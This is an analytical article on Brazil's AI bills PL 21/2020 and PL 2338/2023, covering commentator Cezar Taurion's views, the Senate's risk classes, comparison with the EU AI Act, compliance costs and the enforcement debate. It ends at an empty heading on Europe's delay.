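# Cezar Taurion on Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 and the regulation of AI

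## Taurion and Brazil's first AI bill, 2020 to 2022

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. Its Congress has been trying to write one since 2019, and most of the debate has been about two bills. PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) consisted mainly of principles, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021. The Senate instead passed its own bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024, with stricter duties for AI systems that could do more harm. On 1 October 2026 that bill was still before the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

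Cezar Taurion, a consultant and columnist, has written about AI for Brazilian managers through much of this period. *We have to prepare our society for the 21st century* (2015), an interview with RNP, Brazil's academic computer network, describes him as founding partner and chief executive of Litteris Consulting, with more than 30 years in information technology, a background in economics, a master's in computer science and an MBA in services marketing. By January 2017 he was a partner at KICK Ventures, according to his byline in *Não é o peixe grande que come o peixe pequeno* (2017). Castro, Taurion and Romeira's *Transformação Digital*, a set of slides for a webinar of the accounting firm Grant Thornton, lists him as vice-president for consulting and innovation at CiaTécnica. Freeman's *Who is Cezar Taurion?* adds that he was an IBM executive and has more than 72,000 followers. Freeman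 works for Favikon, which sells influencer marketing, and urges brands to hire Taurion, so the profile's praise should be given little weight.

These roles are somewhat relevant to interpreting Taurion's views on regulation. A digital transformation consultant earns money from companies that adopt AI, so a law that makes adoption more expensive could leave him with fewer clients. But it could also bring him work, since companies pay consultants to help them comply.

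### Two houses and two kinds of law

An ordinary bill in Brazil must pass both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. A bill proposed by a member of Congress starts in that member's house. In each house a rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, writes an opinion on it and may offer a substitute text (*substitutivo*) that fully redrafts the original. If the second house amends the bill, it returns to the first, which makes the final decision to accept or reject the amendments. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, in whole or in part, and Congress can override a veto.

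The two AI bills reflect different ideas of what an AI law should contain. A principles-based law states a general aim, such as that AI should not discriminate, and leaves each sector's regulator to work out the detailed duties. A risk-based law puts software that sorts job applications, for example, into a risk class with set duties, such as assessing likely harms. Companies that use the software then know more precisely what they must do, but Congress has to decide in advance which uses are dangerous, and may guess wrong.

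In *Tendências e desafios na regulação da inteligência artificial*, a paper for the think tank Instituto Millenium, Ferreira (2024) distinguishes countries that centralise AI regulation from those that leave it to sector regulators. The sector approach is attractive in banking or medicine, where Brazil has a central bank and a health agency that already know the field. It is weaker for recruitment software, which companies in every sector use and which has no specialist agency.

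### What PL 21/2020 contained

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, introduced the bill in early 2020, and by 12 February it was with the Chamber's science and technology committee, according to Krost's *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial*. Bismarck's draft was more demanding than the text that later passed. It gave people affected by an AI system a right to information about the criteria behind the system. It also provided for an "AI impact report", in which developers and operators would describe a system and their measures against its risks. Public authorities could ask them to publish the report.

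The bill moved faster in 2021. In April the federal government adopted a national AI strategy, with legislation and ethical use as one of its themes, and the European Union began to debate its own AI law. Participants in a Senado Federal session that year noted the European debate and that PL 21/2020 had begun to move in the Chamber under urgency, a procedure that lets the full house vote without waiting for each committee to finish. In September 2021, a technical note by the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2021) included a table of suggested rewording, so at that point the organisation was still responding to the bill's flaws by proposing changes. The rapporteur, Luisa Canziani, offered a substitute text, which the Chamber approved on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15.

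Article 2 of that text defines an AI system as a computational process that works towards objectives set by people. By processing data, it can "learn to perceive and interpret" its surroundings and interact with them, and it produces predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article lists machine learning, systems based on logic or knowledge, and statistical methods as examples. It exempts automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn.

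Many logic-based systems follow fixed rules and never learn, so the definition appears to include them while the exemption appears to exclude them. This would matter to someone denied a benefit by a public agency that used a fixed scoring formula. The formula could do as much harm as a trained model, but the law would not cover it. Oliveira, in *Desafios da regulação do digital e da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, argues that legislators need clear definitions, classifications and measures of risk to protect citizens without blocking progress. PL 21/2020 did not yet have a clear definition.

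The principles in Article 5 are beneficial purpose, the centrality of the human being, non-discrimination, the pursuit of neutrality, transparency, security, responsible innovation and the availability of data. The transparency principle would give people a right to know when they are talking to a chatbot, and a right to know the general criteria of a system that poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights, subject to trade secrets. Under the availability of data, training a system on copyrighted works would not infringe copyright as long as it did not harm the normal exploitation of the works.

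The bill's wording on discrimination drew some of the sharpest criticism. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), submitted to the Senate by IRIS, an internet research institute in Belo Horizonte, objects that the bill merely called for mitigating the possibility of discriminatory use and recommended that developers and operators "seek to identify and mitigate" biases contrary to existing law. IRIS found "important and dangerous gaps" in this wording and said it conflicted with the Constitution and with the Inter-American convention against racism, which Brazil had recently ratified. The objection is a good one, because the clause asked only for effort, and a company that found bias and failed to remove it could say that it had complied. The clause also covered only biases that the law already forbade, so it is hard to see what it would have added.

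Article 6 limited further regulation by the state. Public authorities were to make specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. They were to act through the competent body of each sector and analyse a rule's impact before adopting it. Any intervention had to be proportionate to concrete risks, weighed against the system's benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI. Article 9 reserved lawmaking on AI to the federal level, which would have excluded states and cities.

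PL 21/2020 also referred to risk, so the usual contrast between a bill of principles and a bill of risks is a little too simple. The bills differed in how they used risk. Under PL 21/2020, a regulator had to meet a risk test before it could intervene. The bill did not prohibit any use of AI, and for high-risk systems the main consequence was that authorities could request information about safety measures.

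The bill had no penalties of its own. A technical note from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a university and research foundation, discusses the nature of the bill's provisions and the absence of penalties under one heading, and describes articles 3 to 6 as an "ethical frame" (FGV, 2022). The note concerns Bismarck's draft, but Canziani's substitute text added no penalties either. Pinheiro (2024), in *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal*, used PL 21/2020 to ask whether ethics is enough to regulate AI alone or needs a legal framework as well.

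So light a law can reasonably be defended on the ground that other laws already applied to companies that used AI. In 2021 these included the consumer code, the anti-discrimination statutes and the data protection law, which allowed people to request a review of decisions made solely by automated means. If existing law reaches the harm, a second set of penalties adds little but cost. But this defence depends on injured people being able to win under existing law, and the bill would have made that harder. It made fault the default rule for liability, so outside consumer cases and claims against the state, the victim would generally have had to show that a developer or operator had behaved wrongly, which is difficult when the system's workings are a trade secret. *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, by Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, examines the bill against the growth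 of strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault, and its subtitle refers to advances and setbacks.

### Taurion's writing in these years

No known text by Taurion from before 2023 discusses PL 21/2020 or the regulation of AI in general, though he may have written some. His known writing from the period is about using the technology. He wrote a column called "Mente Programada" (Programmed Mind) for the business news site NeoFeed, and the columns on the site's *machine learning* page date from September 2019 to August 2022. They cover topics such as supervised and unsupervised learning and how to present a machine learning project to a chief executive.

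According to the summary of Taurion's 21 November 2019 column on NeoFeed's *deep learning* page, obstacles are "absolutely not" a reason to give up on AI, and understanding them helps companies adopt the technology without false expectations. But he did not promote AI uncritically. In February 2022 he cited estimates that 80% of machine learning projects never get past the prototype. A slide in *IA na indústria*, his talk for manufacturers, gives a rule of thumb that every real spent on developing an algorithm requires a hundred more to deploy and support it. On that view, the cost of a legal duty would probably weigh most at deployment, where most of the money already goes.

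Taurion came closest to the subject of regulation in a column of 29 April 2022 on whether machines will replace people. According to NeoFeed's summary, he argued that we have far more to fear from humans who do not think than from intelligent machines, and that the machines will create economic value through new products and business models. This view supports the case for AI laws about as well as the case against them. If the technology is not the danger, such laws may seem unnecessary, but both of Brazil's bills place their duties on the people and companies that build and operate AI, and rules are a natural response to human carelessness.

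In his column of 21 June 2022, Taurion similarly wrote that machines do not learn on their own but depend on a great deal of prior human work to collect, curate and label data. Much of the bias in such systems enters through that work. A reader who accepted his account would have some reason to want article 5 to do more than encourage people to look for bias, though Taurion did not draw that conclusion in the column's summary.

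Taurion's focus was more commercial in the 2015 interview with RNP. He said that data are to the knowledge society what oil was to the industrial one, and that a telephone company could find value for restaurants in its records of people's movements while keeping the data confidential. He also warned that Brazil would lose ground and go on exporting commodities if its universities did not prepare for a more competitive world. He was talking about education, and the AI bills did not yet exist, so it would be a stretch to count this remark as a view on them, even though worry about falling behind is common among opponents of strict AI laws.

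### The commission of jurists

When PL 21/2020 reached the Senate, the Senate already had AI bills of its own. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* lists PL 5051/2019, in which Styvenson Valentim proposed principles for the use of AI, and PL 872/2021, in which Veneziano Vital do Rêgo proposed ethical guidelines. In 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of jurists to help draft a substitute text for all three bills. This mandate appears on the title page of the commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final*. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the legal scholar Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, according to *Contribuições para regulação de inteligência artificial* (2022), a submission by the law firm Peck Advogados.

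The commission's first public hearing addressed what exactly a law on AI should regulate, according to a Senado Federal transcript. On 13 May 2022, the commission held panels on civil liability and on which body should enforce the law, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). PL 21/2020 had proposed fault-based liability and enforcement by sector regulators, but the commission evidently did not regard either question as settled.

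Some who wrote to the commission expected a revision. TozziniFreire Advogados (2022), another law firm, took PL 21/2020 as the "starting point" for regulation in Brazil. De Conti (2022), in *Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil*, commented on the text of each of the three bills. In December 2022 the commission instead delivered a new draft, organised around the rights of affected people and classes of risk, and Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

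An article on the news site RedeGN criticizes the commission for not justifying its decision to start again, at least in its final report. It suggests that the reason may have been rivalry between the two houses, or growing hostility to large technology companies, whose interests critics had accused PL 21/2020 of serving. The content of the new text also has a simpler explanation. The three bills the commission had to replace all consisted largely of principles, and combining them would have produced more principles, with liability and enforcement still open to dispute.

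That explains why there was a new text but not why there was a new bill, because the mandate was for a substitute, which the Senate could have attached to PL 21/2020. Whatever the motive, the choice affected which house decides last. If the senators had amended the Chamber's bill, it would have gone back to the deputies for the final decision. Because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, any changes the deputies make must return to the senators, who can reject them.

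## The Senate bill and its risk classes, 2023 to 2024

Pacheco's bill became the centre of the Senate's work on AI, and most later argument about AI law in Brazil concerns some version of it. No known text by Taurion from 2023 or 2024 discusses the bill, its risk classes or the European law that influenced it. He comes closest in a June 2026 iMasters column, *Quando a IA deixa de ser tecnologia e vira infraestrutura estratégica*, which mentions AI regulation only in passing.

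The bill changed considerably between May 2023 and the Senate's vote on 10 December 2024, so some objections to the first version do not apply to the later one.

### The text of May 2023

*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) proposed national rules for developing, deploying and using AI, to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. Before putting any AI system on the market, the supplier had to carry out a preliminary assessment to determine its risk class and keep a record of the assessment. Because suppliers have an interest in judging their own products harmless, the bill let the supervising authority reclassify a system and order a fuller assessment.

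The bill prohibited AI systems that it classed as excessive risk. These were systems that use subliminal techniques to lead people into harmful behaviour, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, and universal scores that public authorities might use to decide who gets access to goods, services or public policies. Police could use continuous facial recognition in public places only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it.

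The high-risk list was much longer, with 14 entries. They included systems that assess students, screen job applicants, rate creditworthiness, assist judges, help to diagnose patients, steer vehicles or control borders. Companies could sell and use such systems, but they had to document them, log their operation, test their reliability, take measures against bias and arrange for human oversight. They also had to produce an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's foreseeable harms and benefits, the likelihood of the harms and what the company had done about them. The people who carried out the study had to be independent in their role, and the company had to publish the study's conclusions, apart from trade secrets.

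The bill gave people affected by AI the right to know in advance that they were dealing with an AI system, ask for an explanation of a decision, contest it and ask for a human to take part. A company had 15 days to supply an explanation and could extend that period once.

The authority could add uses to the list of high-risk systems if they met at least one of several criteria, such as operating on a large scale, affecting vulnerable groups or causing harm that is hard to reverse. It first had to consult any relevant sector regulator, hold a public consultation and analyse the effects of the change.

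This power partly answers one of the main early objections to the bill. In RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, the lawyer Pedro Ramos argued that innovation would quickly make a list of high-risk systems written into the law outdated. With this power, the list could be updated without Congress amending the law each time, though the authority's procedure could easily take a year or more. Ramos, who advises technology companies, made a better point when he noted that the industries that use AI had hardly participated in the jurists' debates. He wanted the Senate to hear from farming, car manufacturing, energy and others. The same AI technique can pose little risk in one industry and be dangerous in another, and people who work in an industry are more likely to know how risky it is there.

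ABES (2023), an association of software companies, preferred something closer to PL 21/2020. In a November 2023 note, it cited countries that had deliberately kept to principles and voluntary agreements until international rules became clearer. It also recommended President Biden's executive order of 30 October as a benchmark for Brazil, because the order worked through federal agencies, sector by sector. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it proved a poor model of legal certainty. The argument for using sector regulators does not depend on the order, and the Senate later adopted part of that approach.

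On the other side, *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, argued that regulation was essential to stop AI from reproducing structural discrimination. The coalition wanted developers to take active responsibility from the design stage onwards. The bill's duties to test for bias and assess impact before use fit this demand much better than PL 21/2020 did.

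### The substitute texts and the vote

The Senate created a temporary committee for the AI bills in August 2023, with Carlos Viana as chair and Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes presented a substitute text on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, completed its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) two weeks later. The note mentioned the short deadline for comments and covered only a few points that were either simple or important.

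The committee planned to vote in July, but Viana postponed the vote, according to Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site. The site said lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, along with resistance from the right, had prevented an earlier vote. Brasil de Fato is not neutral about those groups, but Senado Federal records do show pressure to loosen the bill. Amendment 135 would have deleted the rules on preliminary assessment, and amendment 136 would have left sector regulators to define high risk after studying the effects of regulation. The records also show that a later amendment sought three seats for employers' confederations in the new supervisory system.

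Gomes presented a new version on 28 November and kept adjusting it. The committee approved the text on 5 December and the full Senate on 10 December, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, as Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows.

The biggest concession to industry concerned the preliminary assessment, which the May 2023 text required of every supplier. Under the Senate text it is good practice for most systems and compulsory only for general-purpose and generative AI, meaning models that can serve many purposes or produce text, images and other content. This saves paperwork for companies whose software is plainly harmless. A use on the high-risk list brings the same duties whether or not the company has assessed its system, but a company that never does so may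 not notice that it is on the list.

The Senate added autonomous weapons, systems for producing child sexual abuse material, and systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes to the list of prohibited uses. The May 2023 text had treated such crime prediction as high risk, so police could have used it after an impact assessment. The Senate text also prohibits live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as the search for missing people and criminal investigations that a judge has authorised. Outside the exceptions, this bans live mass surveillance with facial recognition. Brasil de Fato misclassified that use when it told readers that facial recognition could be low risk for unlocking a phone and high risk for mass surveillance in public.

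Social networks gained most from the final negotiations. An earlier version of the bill listed the algorithms that recommend and distribute online content as high risk, but Gomes removed them from the list to win the opposition's support. According to a summary by the Câmara dos Deputados, the bill does not apply to the moderation of online content, national defence, private use without an economic purpose, or research and testing before release.

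The Senate text also gives everyone affected by an AI system rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but only people affected by high-risk systems can demand an explanation, contest a result or obtain human review. The May 2023 text made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Under the Senate text, courts instead apply the consumer and civil codes and consider how autonomous and how risky the system is. A judge can still shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim would struggle to prove the case.

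The largest fine stayed at R$50 million per infraction, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reports. For a private company, the fine can reach 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, up to that ceiling. A group with revenue of R$100 million there therefore risks at most R$2 million per infraction, and the ceiling limits the fine only when revenue exceeds R$2.5 billion. The authority can also suspend a system, which may well worry a large company more than the fine.

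### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a retail chain in Recife receives 3,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys software that ranks the applicants, and its managers interview only the top 200.

Under PL 21/2020, the chain would have had few duties beyond trying to find and reduce unlawful bias. An applicant might have been able to learn the software's general criteria. The chain would not have faced a fine under the bill, and a rejected applicant who sued would generally have had to prove the chain was at fault.

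The Senate text lists recruiting, screening and evaluating job candidates as high-risk uses of AI. The chain, which uses the hiring system, is the deployer (*aplicador*), and the software company is the developer. The bill gives duties to both. The chain must keep records of how it uses the system, check the results for bias and put someone in charge of oversight. The bill also requires an impact assessment, and each company's share of that work depends on its role. The developer knows how the model works, and the chain knows who applied and who got an interview, so neither could do a good assessment alone.

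An applicant ranked 900th could ask why, contest the ranking and ask for a person to review it. The right to human review goes beyond Brazil's data protection law, which does not guarantee it. The ANPD, the data protection authority, would supervise the chain because it oversees sectors that have no regulator of their own.

The Senate text exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the outcome. This would probably cover a tool that converts CVs into one format. The chain's ranking would not qualify because it keeps 2,800 people from reaching an interview, although the chain could argue that its managers choose whom to hire and the software only sorts the files.

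In Europe, the developer would have most of the duties. The EU AI Act (União Europeia, *Regulamento (UE) 2024/1689 do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho*, 2024) also classes software that filters job applications as high risk. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, check the system against the law's requirements, register it in an EU database and affix the CE mark, which toys and machines also carry. The chain must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform applicants and workers' representatives. As an ordinary private employer, it would not have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, a duty that mostly applies to public bodies and to companies that provide public services, lend money or sell certain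 insurance.

A rejected applicant in Europe can ask the chain to explain the software's role in the decision. The right to human intervention comes from a different law, the EU's data protection regulation, and covers fully automated decisions. Brazil's bill would put both rights in one law. Europe is stricter about some tools, though. It prohibits software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. If the chain analysed applicants' faces for signs of nervousness in video interviews, it would break European law. The Senate text would classify the same tool as high risk and allow it with safeguards.

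### How much Brazil borrowed from Europe

Like the European law, the bill prohibits a few uses, regulates a longer list of high-risk ones and mostly leaves the rest alone, and many of the listed uses are the same in both. Ramos complained in 2023 that the bill followed the European model with little thought for Brazilian conditions, and that Brazil risked becoming a guinea pig for untested rules. Europe had not yet finished its own law, so Brazil could have adopted provisions that Europe later dropped.

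ITS Rio's *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia* (2024) makes a more precise criticism. It compares EU digital law to a tree whose branches make sense only together, and warns that importing one of them may be "incomplete and ineffective". The EU AI Act, for example, can largely leave social networks' recommendation algorithms to the Digital Services Act, which covers large platforms. The Senate took these algorithms off its own list when Brazil had no equivalent law, leaving a gap that Europe does not have. The argument is weaker for data protection and consumer rights, where Brazil has had its own laws for years.

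ITS Rio also counted 39 duties in the European law and 57 in the Brazilian bill as it stood before the final changes. Of the European duties, 38 applied to developers and only 12 to distributors, while 35 of the Brazilian duties applied to suppliers, deployers and distributors alike. These counts are a rough guide to the burden, since telling someone they are talking to a chatbot and certifying a medical device may each count as one duty, but they do show that Brazil spread responsibility more widely. ITS Rio's later *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) added a category for Brazilian duties that apply only to the public sector, and found no Brazilian counterpart to the European law's importers.

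In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, Bruno Bioni, Laura Schertel Mendes and Virgilio Almeida (2025) reject the charge that the Senate text is a copy and argue that Brazil should follow neither the European law nor the much lighter one in Texas. Mendes was the rapporteur of the commission of jurists and Bioni was a member, so they were defending a text that developed from their own draft. Even so, the text gives their argument a fair amount of support.

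The EU AI Act and Brazil's bill differ in purpose. The European law is largely a product safety law for a single market, and one of its aims is to let AI products move freely between member states, a problem Brazil does not have. FIEMG (2025), a study by the industry federation of Minas Gerais, describes the Senate's bill as based on rights, and the bill does set out people's rights before the risk classes. The bill also has rules on civil liability, which the EU AI Act leaves to other laws, and would make AI developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training. The European law requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, but creates no new right to payment.

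Supervision also differs from Europe's, where national authorities enforce most of the law and an AI Office within the European Commission oversees general-purpose models. The Senate text creates the SIA, a national system in which the ANPD coordinates the sector regulators. The central bank would supervise AI in banking and the health agency AI in medicine, much as ABES had wanted, but with duties already fixed in the law. The May 2023 text had left the government to choose the authority.

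Pacheco's original bill hardly mentioned general-purpose models. The jurists had finished their draft days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time of the vote both Brazil and Europe had added rules for such models. The European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Brazil's bill sets no such threshold and defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI with a significant impact on fundamental rights. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025) quotes this definition and proposes adding others to the bill. Developers can check a numerical threshold before training begins, though it can become outdated as they learn to train capable models with less computing power. Under the Brazilian definition,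 they would have to guess what the regulator considers significant.

The European law and the Brazilian bill set very different maximum fines. Under the European law, a large company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A multinational with revenue of €10 billion could pay €300 million in Europe. In Brazil it could pay R$50 million for an infraction, or about €8 million at the exchange rate of December 2024.

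Taurion's June 2026 column in iMasters also addresses Brazil's dependence on foreign countries. The Chamber was by then considering the Senate text, but the column does not discuss its provisions. Taurion was responding to Anthropic's limits on using its models for research on competing systems, and to moves by the US government to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. He calls regulation important but argues that the Brazilian debate focuses too much on it, when the country also needs secure access to models, chips, data centres, energy and skilled people. Brazil's national AI plan foresees about R$23 billion of investment, and he has more doubts about the country's ability to carry out its plans than about the plans themselves.

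This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but the Senate text could do little about it, since a Brazilian law cannot force a foreign company to keep selling its models in Brazil. Someone could also agree with the whole column and still want the bill and its risk classes, because even with secure access to the best models, the applicant in Recife would not know why the software had ranked them 900th.

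## The bill in the Chamber, 2025 to 2026: costs to innovation and the capacity to enforce

The Chamber received the Senate text in March 2025, and there is no sign that it had voted on the bill by early December 2026. Much of the debate since then has been about what the law would cost companies and whether Brazil has regulators who could enforce it.

### Passage through the Chamber

A special committee on the bill began work in May 2025. It replaces the standing committees that would otherwise examine the bill one after another, so it should be quicker. Its rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba. Its chair, Luisa Canziani, wrote the substitute text of PL 21/2020, a far lighter AI bill that she had already guided through the Chamber.

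The committee held hearings during 2025. Carneiro and Fernandes, who advise the Chamber on technology law, summarized the 16 September hearing. They write that Renan Gaya of the Ministry of Management spoke about the rapid spread of AI and the concentration of the market, mostly in the United States.

The year ended without a vote, and on 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out holding one that week, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Ribeiro had not finished his report, overdue business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. The Senate can reject any changes the deputies make, and an agreement beforehand could prevent that.

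Narrower bills advanced in the meantime. Later that month the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on consumer rights, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination. Much of this overlaps with the Senate text, but a consumer law would probably not help a job applicant, who is not buying anything from the employer. Senado Notícias also mentions 2026 bills on using AI to monitor people who have attacked women and on governing AI in the public sector. Congress may find it easier to pass rules piece by piece, but then a person's rights would depend on whether they encountered the software as a customer, a patient or an employee.

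Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). By then the campaign for October's general election was under way, which probably slowed the bill. But the Chamber took up other technology legislation after the election. In *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, from the Câmara dos Deputados, Motta welcomes the Chamber's approval of a bill on competition in digital markets. He says that such a fast-changing market needs clear rules, which is much the same argument that supporters of an AI law make.

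The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, many unfinished bills then lapse, but bills from the Senate, including PL 2338/2023, carry over. The special committee will end with the legislature. If the Chamber has not voted by then, the new deputies will have to decide how to examine the bill and may choose a new rapporteur, who need not keep anything Ribeiro has drafted.

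### What compliance would cost

The most expensive duties in the Senate text apply mainly to high-risk systems, and the burden depends heavily on the size of the company. If a startup that sells software to help doctors read X-rays spends R$200,000 on documentation and tests, the cost per hospital is R$1,000 with 200 hospitals as customers and R$40,000 with five. Each hospital also has to keep records and have someone oversee the software, and those costs do not fall as the startup grows. Some of the work would not be new to this startup, because the health agency Anvisa already regulates such software as a medical device, but it would be new to a startup that sells software for grading students.

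The European Commission estimated these costs in 2021, in the impact assessment for its own AI law. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value, an unwelcome expense but unlikely to make a good product unviable. However, the estimate came from the body proposing the law, and an average is a poor guide to the costs for a startup with five customers.

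Better evidence of what companies actually do comes from a study of Google's app store by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. They found that after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps left the store and launches of new apps fell by about half. This effect is large enough that the worry about innovation shouldn't be dismissed. Still, the European regulation applied to almost any app that handled personal data, while the Brazilian bill's heaviest duties apply to a limited list of uses. The number of apps is also an imperfect measure of the harm, because some of those that disappeared may have been misusing people's data.

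The evidence for Brazil itself is thinner. According to a May 2026 critique in Jornal Empresas & Negócios, the country has more than 15,000 early-stage companies. About 1,400 of them use AI as their core technology, a group that grew by over 40% in two years. Only 2.7% of investment comes from abroad, and the article warns that badly drafted rules would burden an already fragile sector. It adds that startups with foreign funding tend to grow four to ten times faster. But foreign investors presumably choose startups that are already growing quickly, and they were investing little before Brazil had any AI law. The critique's totals do not show how many of the 1,400 sell high-risk systems, which is the number that matters most.

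The same critique lists strict and joint liability for developers and operators as the first of three critical problems in the bill. This describes the May 2023 text better than the Senate text, which refers courts to the consumer and civil codes. The consumer code often makes suppliers jointly liable without proof of fault, so a startup could well face such a claim. But it could face the same claim today, so rejecting the bill would not protect it.

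Startupi's *Regulação de IA não assusta empresas* (2026) reports that executives at some large companies have kept their investment plans as AI laws advance, and that they see rules as a chance to use AI more widely. It likens the situation to Brazil's debate. Rules could plausibly widen AI use, because a bank's lawyers may block a useful system when they cannot tell what the law allows. But large companies already have compliance departments, and they may even benefit from a law that their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with.

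Bioni and colleagues reject the idea that regulation kills innovation, and point to Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology executives asked the US Congress for extensive regulation in 2023, and that the industry took a very different position two years later, a change they attribute partly to its new closeness to the Trump administration. That is a reason to be suspicious of the industry's warnings, but not to think them false. Pix is a good example of what a regulator can do for innovation, but the central bank built it as public infrastructure and had the engineers and the authority to make large banks join. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a startup is required to write an impact assessment.

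Under the Senate text, regulators could set up sandboxes, where a company tests a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. They are also supposed to treat small companies and startups more lightly. Regulators would write most of the details, so a startup cannot yet work out how much it would save. If they are short of staff, the sandboxes may open late or have few places, and the companies with the least money will be hurt most.

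Delay also makes it harder for companies to prepare. In its August 2025 study of the bill for companies, FIEMG warned that the text could still change before it became law. A company that builds a compliance programme now may have to rebuild it, while one that waits may have to rush. Macario (2026) reports in *Especialistas defendem equilíbrio na regulação da IA no Brasil* that speakers at Febraban Tech, the banking federation's technology conference, called in August 2026 for rules that reconcile innovation with legal certainty, data protection and risk management. Few people would disagree with that aim, but it is too general to show Ribeiro which duties to cut.

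### Who would enforce the law

Besides coordinating the SIA, the ANPD would have to write general rules and supervise the sectors without a regulator, which include most shops, factories and private employers.

According to slides from the September 2025 hearing, which the Câmara dos Deputados published, the ANPD may not be the right body because its expertise is in personal data and most uses of AI do not involve it. That may be true of AI in general, since software that predicts when a pump will fail needs no personal data, but it is much less true of the high-risk list. Systems that screen job applicants, assess students or help to diagnose patients all depend on personal data, so the ANPD would know part of the subject well. It would have more to learn about testing whether a model is accurate and how it behaves when conditions change.

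The slides propose that ministries, including those of labour, culture, agriculture and justice, should regulate the sectors that have no agency, using their own structures and after receiving training. The labour ministry surely understands recruitment better than the ANPD does. But ministers serve at the president's pleasure, and some ministries use AI themselves. The Ministry of Justice oversees the federal police, so it could have to judge the facial recognition systems of its own officers. Several ministries would also have to hire AI specialists at once, when one agency already struggles to find enough.

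The ANPD has become stronger since the Senate voted. In September 2025 the government turned it into a full regulatory agency, with more autonomy and 200 new posts for specialists, and Congress confirmed the change in early 2026. But the agency still has to recruit these specialists through public examinations and train them. It also has to enforce a new law on protecting children online, which Brazil adopted in September 2025. The same staff would have to divide their time between children's safety, ordinary data protection and AI.

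Supporters of regulation worry about the SIA too. In October 2025, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) proposed improvements to the bill's drafting. Its chapter on the SIA runs to about 20 pages, far longer than its chapter on risk classes. Page counts are a crude guide, but they suggest that the organisation, which broadly supports the bill, thought the enforcement system needed more improvement than the risk classification.

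Even a well-staffed ANPD might lack valid powers. Brazil's Constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal administrative bodies, and the Supreme Court has applied this rule to laws that change what such bodies do. PL 2338/2023 would create the SIA and give the ANPD new duties, but a senator proposed it. Under the Court's rulings, the president's signature would not cure this defect. A company facing a R$50 million fine would have a strong incentive to challenge the law on this ground.

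The bill's defenders could reply that the regulators already have power over their own sectors and that the SIA only coordinates them. This argument is fairly strong for the central bank, which supervises banks whatever software they use, but weak for the ANPD, which would gain authority over systems that handle no personal data.

In December 2025 the executive sent Congress its own bill to create the SIA, which should answer the objection if it passes. Bills from the president start in the Chamber, so if Congress handles the two bills separately, the deputies will have the last word on the regulator and the senators will have the last word on the duties it enforces. Congress could then pass one bill without the other, leaving Brazil with duties that no one can validly enforce or a regulator with little to do. Combining the bills in Ribeiro's substitute text would avoid this, but would give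 the two houses one more thing to agree on before a vote.

### Europe's delay

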